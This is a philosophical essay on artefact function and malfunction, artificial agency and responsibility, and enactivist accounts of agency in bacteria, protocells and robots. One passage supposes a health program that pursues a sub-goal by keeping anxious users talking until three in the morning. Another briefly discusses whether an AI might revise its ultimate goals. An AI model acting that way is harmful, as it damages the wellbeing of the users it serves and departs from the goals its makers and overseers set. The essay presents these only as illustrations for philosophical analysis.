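Some uses of the word "function" set no standard that a thing could fail to meet. Robert Cummins (not the Cummins who criticised the enactivists) defined a thing's function as its contribution to some capacity of a larger system that one wants to explain. In the water cycle, the function of clouds is to produce rain, but a cloud that drifts past without raining has not malfunctioned. As Millikan observes, a washing machine also rattles dishes in the cupboard and warms the room. Someone has to specify that clean clothes are the result to explain, and under what conditions. If one wants to explain how the health program heats a phone, even its worst alerts are not malfunctions.

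Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, defines malfunction for cases where there is a standard. An artefact malfunctions when a competent person tries to use it for an intended function, in conditions it was designed for, and it fails to perform that function even though doing so is physically possible. A car that does not start because it has no petrol is therefore not malfunctioning, and neither is a computer that a two-year-old cannot operate. Baker also excludes amulets and perpetual motion machines, because they could not do what their makers intend however well they were made.

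Her definition separates several ways the health program might go wrong. If a bug swaps two users' scores and the wrong one gets an alert, that is a malfunction. If someone writes in a language the designers never prepared for, the program may miss an obvious warning without malfunctioning. If what people tell the program carried no information about their risk, the program would be closer to an amulet, and looking for the fault in its code would be a mistake.

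A needless alert caused by deliberate caution is harder to classify. It is a failure if the program's intended function is to flag people who are at risk, but not if the function is to flag people who might be at risk. Baker's definition takes the intended function as given, so it doesn't determine which description is correct.

### Can norms apply to artefacts themselves?

People say that a pen ought to write and that the program ought to have flagged a certain user. Some philosophers deny that such sentences are normative in their own right. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, says this follows from theories that explain norms through reasons, because only people can have reasons to act. Joseph Raz holds that one element of any norm is the people who are required to act. Jonathan Dancy holds that "a knife ought to be sharp" is normative only if it favours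 some action, for instance by giving an engineer a reason to make sharp knives. On this view, a complaint about the health program has to be about what engineers, clinics or users ought to do.

Vaesen defends norms about artefacts themselves, which he thinks engineers need to make sense of their work. A critic could say that "ought", when applied to an artefact, only expresses an expectation. Vaesen answers that someone who dropped a pen and saw it fail to fall would be astonished, but would not call it a bad pen, as she would if it released no ink. People can even hold an artefact to a standard they don't expect it to meet. A driver who finds that he left his headlights on all night does not expect the car to start, but still says that it ought to.

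The critic could also translate the sentence into one about a person's duty. Vaesen's counterexample is a car whose parts have worn out with age. The car is a poor means of transport, but nobody, including the manufacturer, did anything wrong. Similarly, if the expressions people use for distress change over the years, the health program will miss more of them, even though its designers did their job well.

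The old car shows that an artefact can be bad without its designer being at fault. But its badness may still depend on people's reasons, because a car that will not start gives its owner a reason to repair it or take the bus. Dancy could say that calling the car bad means only that it gives people such reasons. Vaesen concedes that his arguments may not be decisive, and bases his case partly on how useful the idea is.

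Vaesen proposes reading such norms as conditional. If a machine is to count as an adding machine, it ought to produce eleven when given seven and four. The condition supplies an ideal against which one can judge the machine without knowing how it works inside. Likewise, the health program ought to flag nearly everyone at risk if it is to count as a cautious monitor, but no more than 100 people if it is to count as a source of call lists for this clinic. Both claims are true, and they are about the program rather than anyone's conduct. But nothing in the program requires it to count as one or the other. So even if Vaesen is right that the norm applies to the artefact, people still supply the condition that makes it the relevant norm.

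### Popa's argument

Popa reaches a similar conclusion by considering autonomy. She considers only systems that can do more than follow a fixed sequence of steps, which excludes a chatbot with a limited set of replies. The health program might qualify if it can recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance and choose a suitable response. Such a system adjusts its behaviour to pursue a goal, and the designers supplied this program's goal when they decided that it should encourage people to seek help.

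Popa concludes that human goals are part of artificial agency, because without them we can't say what the system is doing. She therefore objects to Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction, which leave goals out. The program can still be a minimal agent, but in her view, pursuing its own goals would require a more advanced kind of agency.

The sub-goals that Popa allows a system to find for itself do not change this. The health program might discover that short messages get more people to call a helpline and start keeping its messages short, but it should give that up if long messages start to work better. She extends the point to artificial life. Scientists might build organisms that reproduce because that is cheaper than making each generation from scratch, and the offspring would then exist for the research project.

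*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that solving problems requires being able to identify sub-goals and start pursuing them, and that the same features make agency both useful and risky. Suppose the health program finds that longer conversations improve its estimates, so it keeps anxious users talking until three in the morning. This serves a goal the maker chose, but in a way the maker would have rejected.

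Some critics, influenced by Wittgenstein, would object that the program is a mere artefact and that its "goal" is only a way of speaking about causes. Popa replies that minimal agency helps to distinguish AI systems from simpler tools. A hammer's shape makes its use obvious, but the causal chain inside a learning system is long and partly unintelligible, so we need the goal to explain what the system does. This is a good reason to keep track of the goal, but a weaker reason to call the system an agent, because the weather also has long causal chains that are hard to follow. The program also adjusts what it does to reach a result, which is stronger evidence that it is an agent.

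### Who is responsible

Popa insists on human goals mainly to settle who is responsible when such systems do harm. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. Programmers no longer know exactly what the system's code has become, and the system's surroundings shape its behaviour more than its starting conditions do. Training and use are no longer clearly separate, and nobody can control every operation. If no one could have foreseen or prevented the harm, it seems unfair to blame anyone.

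Popa thinks the gap appears only if one looks at the machine's operations and forgets what the machine was for. She would instead ask which human goals the system was meant to serve and which other norms it should not have undermined. In one of Matthias's cases, a robot toy learns to run around the flat and injures a child. It may have served its goal of entertaining the child, but it violated a safety norm that every toy should meet. In another, a Mars rover learns to explore more effectively and falls into a hole, which defeats the purpose of exploring. The health program might classify a user as recovered too early and stop giving advice before a relapse. In each case, people can identify the failure without understanding the learned code, and trace it to the design, the testing or the decision to approve the system.

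This works best when somebody made an identifiable choice. In the invented example, a maker who picks the low threshold after seeing the test results knows that it misses about one person in 20. A clinic that insists on the high threshold accepts that it will miss about five in 20. Either choice may be defensible, and it is clear who made it even though the machine is opaque. Popa also allows for several answers at once. After a road accident, a highway engineer may blame the road surface and a police officer the driver, and both can be right. Similarly, designers, regulators and a doctor who judged the program suitable for a patient may share responsibility.

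Popa's account works less well when nobody foresaw the harm. She says that designers should consider falls into holes once one has happened. That guides later designs, but it doesn't settle whether the designers were to blame for the first fall. She agrees with Matthias that people should not be blamed for what they could not fully control. Her account shows that the toy failed and who ought to fix it, which may be most of what an injured family needs from the manufacturer, but it does not show that anyone was at fault.

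Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio instead describe agency as involving designers, users and the system together. The system contributes causes and the people contribute intentions, and responsibility always belongs to the people. Popa considers this compatible with her view. Calling the program an agent seems to make little difference to responsibility, since people are responsible for what it does under both views.

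### From "people set the goal" to "the goal is not the system's"

Popa's argument needs one more step. The fact that people gave a system its goal does not by itself show that the goal isn't also the system's, since two parties can have the same goal. The removal man got his goal from a customer and may have made it his own. Breeders select sheepdogs to herd, but a dog may still want to herd for its own sake.

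Baker gives another kind of counterexample. She points out that nobody could be in debt in a world without beliefs and intentions, because debts depend on human conventions. But a debt is still real, and it belongs to the debtor. She says malfunctions are real too. When the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, more happened than a rearrangement of particles, even though its being a shuttle depended on what people intended. So a standard can depend on people and still be a real feature of an artefact, though this does not settle whether the standard is the artefact's own.

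Popa contrasts artificial systems with animals, whose goals of survival and reproduction come from nature and nurture. But animals did not choose those goals either, and Dennett has argued that our own purposes also have an outside origin. Popa therefore needs a reason to trace the program's purpose back to its designers and no further. Millikan would trace it further, since in her theory natural selection gives human intentions their functions, and she sees no interesting theoretical line between biological and intentional purposes. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) argues instead that a person's intentions are purposeful in an immediate way that does not reduce to the evolved functions of the brain mechanisms behind them. If that is right, the reason to stop at the designers lies in the nature of intentions, not in the mere fact that the designers' intentions came first.

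The claim that self-set goals are always sub-goals has a similar weakness. If the health program began to work against its maker's aim, Popa could call that a malfunction, and then no behaviour would ever count as the program having a new goal. Her claim is safer as a description of systems that existed when she wrote. She cites a 2019 review by Ezenkwu and Starkey in which most approaches to machine autonomy did not show systems identifying their own goals. The Ethics Blog (2022) discusses the philosopher Totschnig's argument that a future AI with a general understanding of the world might revise even its ultimate goals, and suggests that he may be projecting a human self-image onto machines. That may be true, but it does not show that such a revision is impossible. Today's language-model agents get goals from both training and prompts, and whether they come any closer to revising their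 ultimate goals depends on how they work.

Popa's conclusion is still right for the health program, but the invented example supports it better than the origin of the goal does. If the maker adopted the clinic's aim, the program with the low threshold would go from succeeding to failing without itself changing. It would be no worse off, just as the thermostat is no worse off when someone turns the dial.

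That reason does not extend to every artefact. Popa's reproducing organisms would exist to serve a research project, which would explain why they reproduce. But if they had to keep taking in food to hold themselves together, they could still starve after the project ended.

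## A swimming bacterium: the enactivist criteria for agency

Bacteria live as those imagined organisms would, except that they have no maker whose wishes could compete with their needs. This makes them a good example for enactivists, who look for a system's own purposes in its self-maintenance.

*Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, swims by turning several long filaments called flagella. While its motors turn one way, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along in a fairly straight run. When motors reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles until it points in a new, more or less random direction. The cell cannot aim a run at a source of sugar, but it detects whether the sugar concentration around it has risen or fallen over the last few seconds, and it tumbles less often while the concentration is rising.

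Longer runs toward the sugar are enough to bring the cell to it. Suppose that a cell swims along a line at 20 micrometres per second, that it is equally likely to head either way after each tumble, and that its runs last two seconds toward the sugar and one second away from it. An average pair of runs takes it 40 micrometres forward and 20 back in three seconds, so it approaches the sugar at nearly 7 micrometres per second. Barandiaran and colleagues note that the cell has no access to its own position. A biologist at the microscope can describe a gradient in space, but the cell senses only a single intensity, which changes as its flagella turn and tends to rise.

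The cell also breaks down the sugar for energy to drive its motors and for material to rebuild its membrane, receptors and flagella. A cell that finds no food eventually stops swimming and falls apart. By contrast, the heat that a thermostat switches on does nothing to rebuild the switch.

### Self-production and the edge of viability

In the early 1970s Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana named this kind of organisation *autopoiesis*, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes both the components that carry out those processes and the boundary that holds them together. Their model case was the living cell, whose reactions and membrane sustain each other.

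Maturana and Varela did not at first think that this gave a cell any purposes. They called living systems purposeless machines and attributed all talk of aims to the observer (García-Valdecasas 2021, *On the naturalisation of teleology*). Varela later changed his mind. In a paper with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after Varela's death, he argued that organisms have intrinsic purposes.

Two further ideas explain the change. A cell is *precarious*, meaning that its processes would run down without the activity of the whole cell. It also has *viability conditions*, which it needs to go on existing, such as enough energy and a tolerable amount of salt. Together these imply that some events are good for the cell and others bad.

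Autopoiesis alone gives only a crude version of this standard. Suppose a cell's energy reserve is measured from 0 to 100, and the cell falls apart below 10. The cell is producing itself at both 90 and 15, so by the standard of autopoiesis it is doing equally well at either level. In *Enactivism, action and normativity*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) describe this as an all-or-nothing norm and trace how the philosopher and roboticist Ezequiel Di Paolo tried to improve on it in 2005.

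Di Paolo added a capacity that he called *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can tell, at least when it gets close enough to the edge of viability, whether its state is moving toward that edge or away from it. If it is moving toward the edge, the system acts to slow or reverse the change. A cell with a reserve of 40 that is falling may need to move, while a cell with a reserve of 30 that is rising may not need to do anything. Adaptivity therefore allows a living system to do better or worse without dying, as when it is fatigued or stressed.

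Enactivists use the term *sense-making* for what an adaptive system does with its surroundings. Sugar is food only in relation to a cell that needs it and can digest it, as this bacterium does, and the bacterium responds to sugar differently from the water around it.

### The definition in full

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde used these ideas to define agency. They reviewed how other researchers used the word "agent" and found a common core, which is that a system does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm. They turned this into three conditions. *Individuality* requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings, rather than relying on an observer to do so. *Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to modulate its exchanges with its surroundings in a way that the surroundings typically do not. *Normativity* requires it to do this according to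 a norm that it generates, sustains or has internalised.

These conditions say what to look for. Barandiaran and colleagues also wanted to describe an organisation that would produce all three, without using words such as "action" that already presuppose an agent. In their full definition, a system S is an agent for a particular coupling C with an environment E if and only if two statements hold:

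1. S is an open autonomous system. Each process in it depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation. E consists of the outside processes that can affect S and that S affects. S needs certain conditions, which its own organisation specifies and which depend on E.
2. S modulates C adaptively. It alters the constraints that determine the coupling, and the alteration helps to maintain some of the processes that make up S.

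The first statement determines what belongs to the cell. An enzyme belongs to it because the enzyme depends on other processes there and also supports them. The sugar outside supports the cell but does not depend on it, so the sugar belongs to the environment. The first statement also accounts for the norm, since changes in the cell or its surroundings can help or hinder the network in keeping itself going. The second statement accounts for the asymmetry.

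The phrase "for a particular coupling" makes agency a feature of particular interactions with the world. For example, a kitten is an agent when it crawls toward its mother, but not when she pulls it toward her.

Three equations state the asymmetry more exactly:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S and E are the states of the system and the environment, and t is time. F and G are the rules by which S and E change, and both states appear in both rules because the system and the environment affect each other. Q is all the conditions and constraints under which they interact, including constraints inside each of them. The parameter p represents some of those conditions at a given time, and Δp is a change in them. H is the rule by which the system's own state produces that change, and T is the interval over which this happens.

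The first two equations treat the system and its environment alike, and only the third singles out the system. For the diver on the cliff, S includes the state of her muscles and p includes her contact with the rock. By jumping, she changes p, and from then on her motion is due mostly to gravity. The same movement a few metres inland would produce only a hop, because its effect also depends on the rest of Q. For the bacterium, Q might include the thickness of the liquid and the shape of the cell, while p is the rate at which the motors reverse. The cell lowers that rate for as long as the sugar keeps increasing.

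The definition uses modulation because defining asymmetry by energy misclassifies some cases. Some theorists had proposed that a system acts when it gathers and channels the energy for what happens. But a bird gliding on the wind steers where it wants with small movements of its wings, even though it supplies very little of the energy that carries it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had classed a soaring bird as passive because the bird supplies so little of the energy. Modulation is a better criterion because it counts the bird's steering as action.

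As its proponents admit, whether modulation appears in a model can depend on whether the modeller treats a quantity as a parameter or a variable. If the reversal rate of the motors is included in S, the third equation is absorbed into the first, and the asymmetry disappears from the mathematics although the cell has not changed. Barandiaran and his co-authors reply that some constraints, such as the diver's relation to the cliff edge, cannot easily be absorbed in this way. But they would still like a more principled criterion, and they suspect that it will have to connect asymmetry with the norm that the modulation serves.

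### Five test cases

The paper tries its conditions on five interactions:

| Interaction | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
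| A bacterium swimming up a gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas fails the criteria because its only limits are those of its container. In osmosis, water passes through the cell's membrane because the concentrations on the two sides differ. The cell may benefit, but it does nothing to cause the flow. The cell does cause the flow when it pumps ions out against a difference in concentration, which it can do only by changing what its membrane lets through. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, two theorists of biological autonomy, treat such pumps as one of the simplest examples of a system regulating its own exchanges.

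The tremor starts in the person's own body, but it cannot succeed or fail by any norm that the body generates. A movement that does fail by such a norm can still be an action. The patient with cerebellar damage who spills the water is acting, because each swing of her hand is an attempt to correct the last.

The paper describes the swimming in the fifth case as "metabolic-dependent", which means that the state of the metabolism affects it. If a cell's receptors instead controlled its motors regardless of how the rest of the cell was doing, the cell might starve while swimming toward a sugar it could not digest. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a part which regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the condition of the whole, acts on the system like a constraint from outside. They leave open how to treat reflexes that work this way but still benefit the organism. So swimming toward sugar is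 not enough to make a bacterium a clear case of agency, and a bacterium that did so regardless of its metabolism would be closer to the thermostat than enactivists usually suggest.

### Why the norm would be the cell's own

A bacterium lasts because its processes keep replacing what wears out, whereas a stone lasts because nothing breaks it. The bacterium's processes can continue only within limits that depend on how the cell works, so a change in the water can help or hinder it even if nobody is watching. The cell could thrive while failing a standard that someone else made up, such as glowing under a lamp, but it would die if it failed for long by the standard of its own upkeep.

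Hans Jonas supported his contrast between owned and loaned identity with an argument about artefacts. People give an artefact its identity, he wrote, and they can do so only through their memories and traditions. If a workshop replaces a clock's parts one by one over fifty years, it is the same clock because its owners treat it as the same. But the owners must have an identity too, and if they had borrowed it from someone else, Longin's regress would begin. Jonas concluded that living beings have an original kind of identity on which the identity of artefacts depends. Unlike the clock, a bacterium replaces its own parts.

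Jonas used a similar argument against the feedback theory of purpose, which Sachs (2022) reconstructs in *Naturalized Teleology*. If a human pilot steers a torpedo, the purpose is the pilot's. If engineers replace the pilot with a regulator, the purpose does not pass to the regulator, which cannot hold off its own decay any more than the rest of the torpedo can. The purpose does not pass to the torpedo as a whole either. In Jonas's view, the machine has no needs or concerns.

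Jonas also thought that an all-knowing physicist would see only particles in an organism, much as Dennett's Martians would see only the movements of the stockbroker's fingers. He held that we recognise living things because we are alive ourselves, which would make a science of agency difficult. Sachs accepts the argument about the torpedo but not this further conclusion, because he thinks recent theoretical biology can describe the relevant difference without appealing to anyone's inner experience.

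### Flames, hurricanes and cells

The biology Sachs has in mind comes from Moreno, Matteo Mossio, Leonardo Bich and others. Their central concept is the *closure of constraints*. A constraint is a structure that channels a process, as an enzyme channels a reaction or a membrane limits where molecules can drift. In a cell, constraints such as the enzymes and the membrane depend on one another, so each maintains itself only through the others. The constraints form a closed circle of dependence while matter and energy keep flowing through the cell.

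This separates a cell from other things that persist by being active. A hurricane keeps itself going for days because rising air draws in more moist air to replace it, but it depends on a warm sea and does nothing to keep the sea warm. A cell maintains some of the conditions it depends on, and does so through many different structures. Mossio and Bich, in a 2017 paper that García-Valdecasas quotes, say that such systems "are what they do". On their account, a cell exists partly because the effects of its activity keep it in existence, whereas an explanation of why a hammer exists has to mention carpenters.

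A candle flame is a harder case for Barandiaran's definition than the hurricane. Heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning gives off heat. Each process depends on another, enables another and would stop in isolation, so the flame arguably meets the clause about interdependent processes. But it lacks adaptivity. A shrinking flame melts less wax and so gets less fuel, whereas a bacterium short of sugar changes how it swims.

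In June 2026, López-Díaz and Gershenson nevertheless criticised the definition as too permissive in *A Matter of Time*. They group it with theories that equate agency with robust goal-seeking or self-stabilisation, and object that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, although the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. This objection is fair against anyone who ascribes agency wherever an observer can find a preferred state, but less fair to Barandiaran and his co-authors, who require the norm to come from the system's viability conditions and say explicitly that systems serving only an external function should not count as models of agency.

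Their positive proposal separates four things that other theories tend to merge. A system is autonomous when it regenerates the constraints that make it up. It is goal-directed when it is biased toward staying viable. Agency begins when the system's own organisation lets it adjust its interactions with the world in anticipation of possible futures. Open-endedness is the stronger capacity to remake the variables and norms that define its future viability. The paper derives these from a formal model of a cell that fabricates and assembles its own parts. It then deletes specified relations from the model to obtain a partial order of weaker organisations. This order shows what each organisation retains and is not meant as a sequence of evolutionary stages. Time matters because the constraints in a real cell act, decay and regenerate at different speeds.

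How much this changes the verdict on the bacterium depends on what anticipation requires. A cell that delays tumbling because the sugar has been rising behaves as if the rise will continue. If that counts as anticipation, so does adaptivity, which also involves responding to a tendency before it does damage. If anticipation requires more, some bacteria may be autonomous and goal-directed without being agents. Separating agency from autonomy and goal-directedness is useful either way, because it allows a system to have a norm of its own before it acts in any demanding sense. López-Díaz and Gershenson also warn that purposes grounded in self-maintenance are only one sign among several, and do not by themselves distinguish every organism from every possible machine.

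### Does an agent have to be alive?

These theorists all agree that a bacterium shows how agency can arise, but they disagree about whether it can arise only through metabolism. In 2000, Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno argued that the simplest autonomous agents are chemical systems that actively control their own boundary conditions to maintain themselves. That same year, Wayne Christensen and Cliff Hooker traced agency to the organisation of life, and Moreno developed the approach with Arantza Etxeberria in 2005.

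The argument for this view starts with work in the physicist's sense. A cell uses the energy released by some reactions to drive others that need it, and it uses the products to maintain itself. It can therefore move away from the state it would otherwise settle into. A device that runs on energy someone else has arranged for it would not be the source of its activity in the same way.

Barandiaran and colleagues reply that the definition does not mention chemistry. The interdependent processes could be reactions, large-scale patterns of brain activity, loops between sensing and moving, or social habits. Life is sufficient for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions, but not necessary. A system's identity must be at risk at the relevant level, and the system must compensate for deviations from a norm that arises at that level. A habit that survives only if it is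 exercised could qualify, and roboticists have tried to build machines based on that idea.

The gliding bird shows that an action can use little of the agent's own energy, but it does not settle this dispute. The bird still has a metabolism, and a defender of Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno can say that this is what makes it an agent. A better argument for the broader view is that precarious self-maintenance fully explains why the norm belongs to the cell. If something else were precarious in the same way, it would be arbitrary to exclude it because it was made of different material. The defender of metabolism then has to show that nothing without a metabolism could be precarious in that way, and perhaps she can. When a habit dies out in a robot, the metal and circuits that carried it remain intact, so one may doubt that anything has gone badly for anyone.

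Both sides could accept a synthetic protocell, a simple cell-like system that chemists assemble in the laboratory, as an agent. It would be an artefact in the sense used here because people would have made it, and they might have made it to deliver a drug. But if it built its own membrane, repaired itself and regulated what passed in and out, it would also have viability conditions of its own, like Popa's reproducing organisms. Its need for nutrients would then be its own, even though the purpose of delivering a drug would be derived from its makers.

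In 2009, Barandiaran and his co-authors were optimistic that such systems were within reach. They cited simulations of minimal cells made of lipids and peptides, as well as self-propelled oil droplets, and wrote that even minimal protocells could provide a paradigm case of genuine agency. A droplet that moves by itself is not an agent, however, unless the movement also helps maintain its organisation. López-Díaz and Gershenson report in 2026 that researchers can make a growing share of life's chemical components but still cannot build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. The protocell shows that enactivism allows for artefacts with purposes of their own, but it is not yet a finished example.

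### From "survives" to "ought"

A bacterium without food will die. To say that it ought to find food seems to be a different kind of claim. Barandiaran and his co-authors make both claims. They hold that because a cell is precarious, there is something it ought to do for its own sake, whatever it actually does. A critic can answer that physics provides only a conditional, that the bacterium will die unless it finds food, and that similar conditionals are true of all sorts of things. A puddle will dry up unless it rains, but nobody thinks it ought to rain for the puddle's sake.

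The obvious reply is that a puddle, unlike a cell, does nothing to maintain itself. The cell's norm can take the conditional form that Vaesen proposed for machines. People choose the condition that an adding machine has to meet, and they could use it as a paperweight instead. The cell's condition is that it continues to exist as a cell, and its own processes work to meet that condition. A bacterium that stops maintaining itself eventually stops existing, whereas an adding machine can continue to exist when nobody wants it.

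This reply establishes a standard of success and failure, which is all "norm" has meant so far. It does not give anyone a reason to help the bacterium. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic harms some bacteria without doing anything wrong.

Self-maintenance can also seem to be the wrong standard. Pacific salmon swim up a river, spawn and die. By the standard of self-maintenance, spawning is a failure, yet biologists regard it as a success. Millikan's theory easily explains why, since salmon exist because earlier salmon spawned. Theorists of closure can widen the system from the organism to its lineage, which García-Valdecasas notes is typical of accounts of biological function. But it is doubtful that a lineage marks itself off from its surroundings as a cell does, and if the norm belongs to the lineage, it is no longer clearly the fish's own. The enactivist account is most convincing for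 activities such as feeding and avoiding poison, where the organism that acts is also the one that survives.

### Can a solitary cell have norms?

Heras-Escribano and colleagues object to any attempt to find norms in biology. They admire enactivism for explaining cognition without inner representations, but they think it is wrong to ground norms in biological facts, because they read Ludwig Wittgenstein as showing that no fact can ground a norm. In their view, saying that a bacterium is searching for sugar makes sense of its behaviour but does not report a further fact beyond the movements of its flagella. They compare this with Gilbert Ryle's point that a camera cannot separately record the skill in a performance, because the skill is not an additional event.

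Their second argument is that following a rule requires a difference between what seems right to someone and what is right, and that the rule-follower must be able to discover that she has gone wrong. A two-year-old who repeats a swear word breaks no norm of his own, because he does not know there was anything better to say. People acquire that awareness by growing up among others who correct them, and can then follow rules alone. Robinson Crusoe can name the trees on his island and use the names consistently, provided that somebody else could in principle learn his practice. But a creature that has never taken part in a practice where others correct it has only its natural reactions.

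An enactivist can agree with much of this but deny that it applies to the cell. Barandiaran's definition requires that the cell's activity can go well or badly for the cell, not that the cell follows a rule as a pupil learning to count does. The standard is also public, since any competent biologist can tell whether the cell is failing. Things can go badly even for an animal that has no idea it could be mistaken about anything, as they do for the kitten in the snow.

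The reply concedes part of the enactivist claim, though. Heras-Escribano and colleagues are responding to enactivists who say that a bacterium establishes and follows its own norm, which suggests more than a difference between thriving and dying. Adaptivity narrows the gap, because an adaptive cell registers that it is heading for trouble and changes course, but the cell does not grasp that it had done anything incorrect. It would be clearer to say that the bacterium has a good of its own and acts in ways that serve it, and to keep "following a norm" for creatures that can recognise a mistake. A bacterium could still be a minimal agent in this sense. If the critics are right that all norms are social, a machine would have to be brought up among people who correct it to have norms of its own, and whether it had a metabolism would not matter.

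### Who benefits?

The remaining objection comes from García-Valdecasas, who believes in natural purposes but thinks these theories fail to account for them. He argues that a process has a purpose only if it works for some beneficiary. He describes a chemical loop in which molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up the production of C, and C speeds up the production of A. The loop produces and regenerates its own components, which is most of what autopoiesis requires. But it has no beneficiary, because the new molecules of A are different molecules from the old ones, and "the set" of them is an abstraction.

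Maturana and Varela excluded such loops because they do not make the container that holds them. García-Valdecasas finds this arbitrary, since Varela also said that what matters is the organisation of the processes and not the materials. He raises a similar doubt about the closure of constraints, because the theory does not show that a network of structures that sustain one another, however complex, works for the sake of an individual. He thinks an individual requires a further, higher-order constraint that unifies the network and prevents it from falling apart. He adds that self-organising processes tend to use up the conditions they depend on, as a fire uses up its fuel. His preferred theory, *teleodynamics*, describes several such processes linked so that each restrains the others' tendency to undermine themselves.

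He is right that a loop is not enough, but the definition of agency also requires adaptive modulation. The three molecules in a flask fail this requirement, even if they count as a network, because they do not change how they draw on their surroundings when their supplies run low. In the bacterium, the candidate for a beneficiary is the organised cell, which regulates its exchanges and would cease to exist if that regulation failed. Sachs defends a related answer for closure, arguing that a closed organisation which stays open to matter and energy accounts for what Jonas called "needful freedom", an organism's combination of independence from its surroundings and dependence on them.

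García-Valdecasas could say that this merely assumes the cell is a beneficiary. But his own demand for a higher-order constraint that guards the network also carries a risk, because such a constraint seems to resemble the central controller that Barandiaran and his co-authors rule out. A separate part with a fixed job would stand to the rest of the cell as an engineer stands to a robot. If the constraint is just the way the cell's processes hold one another in check, the two accounts are closer than they look. One would then have to show, for a cell or for anything people build, that the system's activity counteracts its own tendency to run down.

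## Robots and simulated habits that can lose their own stability

Roboticists who accept the enactivist account of the bacterium have tried to build machines that can lose their own stability. Ezequiel Di Paolo, who added adaptivity to that account, complained that a robot's purposes are an achievement of its designer, whereas an animal generates its own. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, explain why better learning would not be enough to change this. If a designer fully specifies what a system is, and the system cannot regenerate its own make-up by acting, it can only follow the laws contained in its design. It may learn a great deal, but it will eventually reach a limit that its designer set on how it can change.

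They leave open the possibility of artificial autonomy, but they think the designer's job is to prepare the materials and conditions under which an agent can form itself.

### Two requirements for enactive AI

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned this idea into two design principles:

1. The system must be capable of generating its own identity as a system, at some level of description.
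2. The system must be able to actively regulate its sensorimotor interaction in relation to a viability constraint.

Sensorimotor interaction is the loop in which what a system senses affects how it moves, which in turn affects what it senses next. The two principles correspond to constitutive autonomy and adaptivity.

Present robots fail the first principle because a robot is the same robot whether it is on or off. Froese and Ziemke also borrow a comparison from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll: a watchmaker makes the hands, springs and cogs first and then assembles them, while a newt starts as a single cell and grows its organs outward from there. Artificial evolution generates many variants of a robot, scores them and breeds new variants from the best. This does not avoid the problem, because someone still has to specify, at least roughly, what the individuals being scored are. Froese and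 Ziemke therefore call the first principle the hard problem of enactive AI. An engineer would have to design an environment that gives rise to an agent, and the agent would then have to behave in the desired way.

If it worked, a system that regulated its own organisation would have the practical benefit of also protecting the mechanism that does the regulating. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room but does nothing to protect itself.

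The second principle is easier to meet because it leaves open where the viability constraint comes from. A designer can impose one to study adaptivity by itself, or it can follow from what the system needs to continue existing. Froese and Ziemke show why the source matters, using a robot imagined by two other researchers, Bourgine and Stewart. The robot drives around on a table, and its constraints are that it must neither stand still nor fall off. Bourgine and Stewart count a system as cognitive if its sensations trigger actions that satisfy a viability constraint, so this robot qualifies. Froese and Ziemke then add a rule that it must stay on one side of the table. By the same definition, the robot now stops being cognitive whenever it crosses the middle, though crossing matters only to the experimenter. Falling off might break the robot, but the rule against standing still is as arbitrary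 as the rule about sides.

### Ashby's essential variables

The idea of a viability constraint goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics. He used the term *essential variables* for quantities closely tied to an animal's survival. An animal dies if some of these, such as the amount of oxygen in its blood, go outside their limits. Others, such as heat on the skin, are signs of approaching danger. In his view, behaviour is adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits.

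Ashby's main contribution was a second feedback loop. In the first loop, an animal responds to its surroundings in its usual way. If those responses let an essential variable leave its limits, the second loop changes how the animal is configured until the variable is back within them. The changes can be random, because only a configuration that brings the variable back is left in place.

Suppose we give the thermostat such a loop, so that it reverses the way its switch works whenever the room goes below 10 degrees or above 30. If someone then replaces the heater with a cooler on a summer day, the room at first keeps getting colder, as before. Just below 10 degrees, the switch reverses, the cooler stops, and the room warms up from outside until the cooler comes on again at 20.5. The device has adapted to a change in the effect of its switch, a test the ordinary thermostat failed. But somebody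 chose the limits of 10 and 30 degrees, just as somebody chose the original setting of 20.

There is also a practical difficulty, which the cognitive scientist David Kirsh raised and Froese and Ziemke take seriously. The same failure can need different repairs in different situations, and a system that registers only that something is wrong cannot tell which repair it needs. Trying configurations at random works for a switch with two settings. But ten such switches have 1,024 configurations, and if only one works and each trial takes a minute, the search takes about 17 hours on average. With thirty switches it takes about 2,000 years. A robot that relies on Ashby's second loop therefore needs a better way to choose changes than picking them at random.

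### The inverted-vision experiment

In 1962, the researcher Taylor described a person who gradually adapted to spectacles that distorted his field of view. Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* reproduced a simple version of this adaptation in 2000 with simulated robots that steer toward lights.

A small network of simulated neurons controlled each robot. The neurons could feed back into one another, and their activity changed continuously. While a neuron's activity stayed within its bounds, its connections did not change. If the activity went out of bounds, a local rule altered the neuron's connections until the activity returned. The neurons' activity took the place of Ashby's essential variables.

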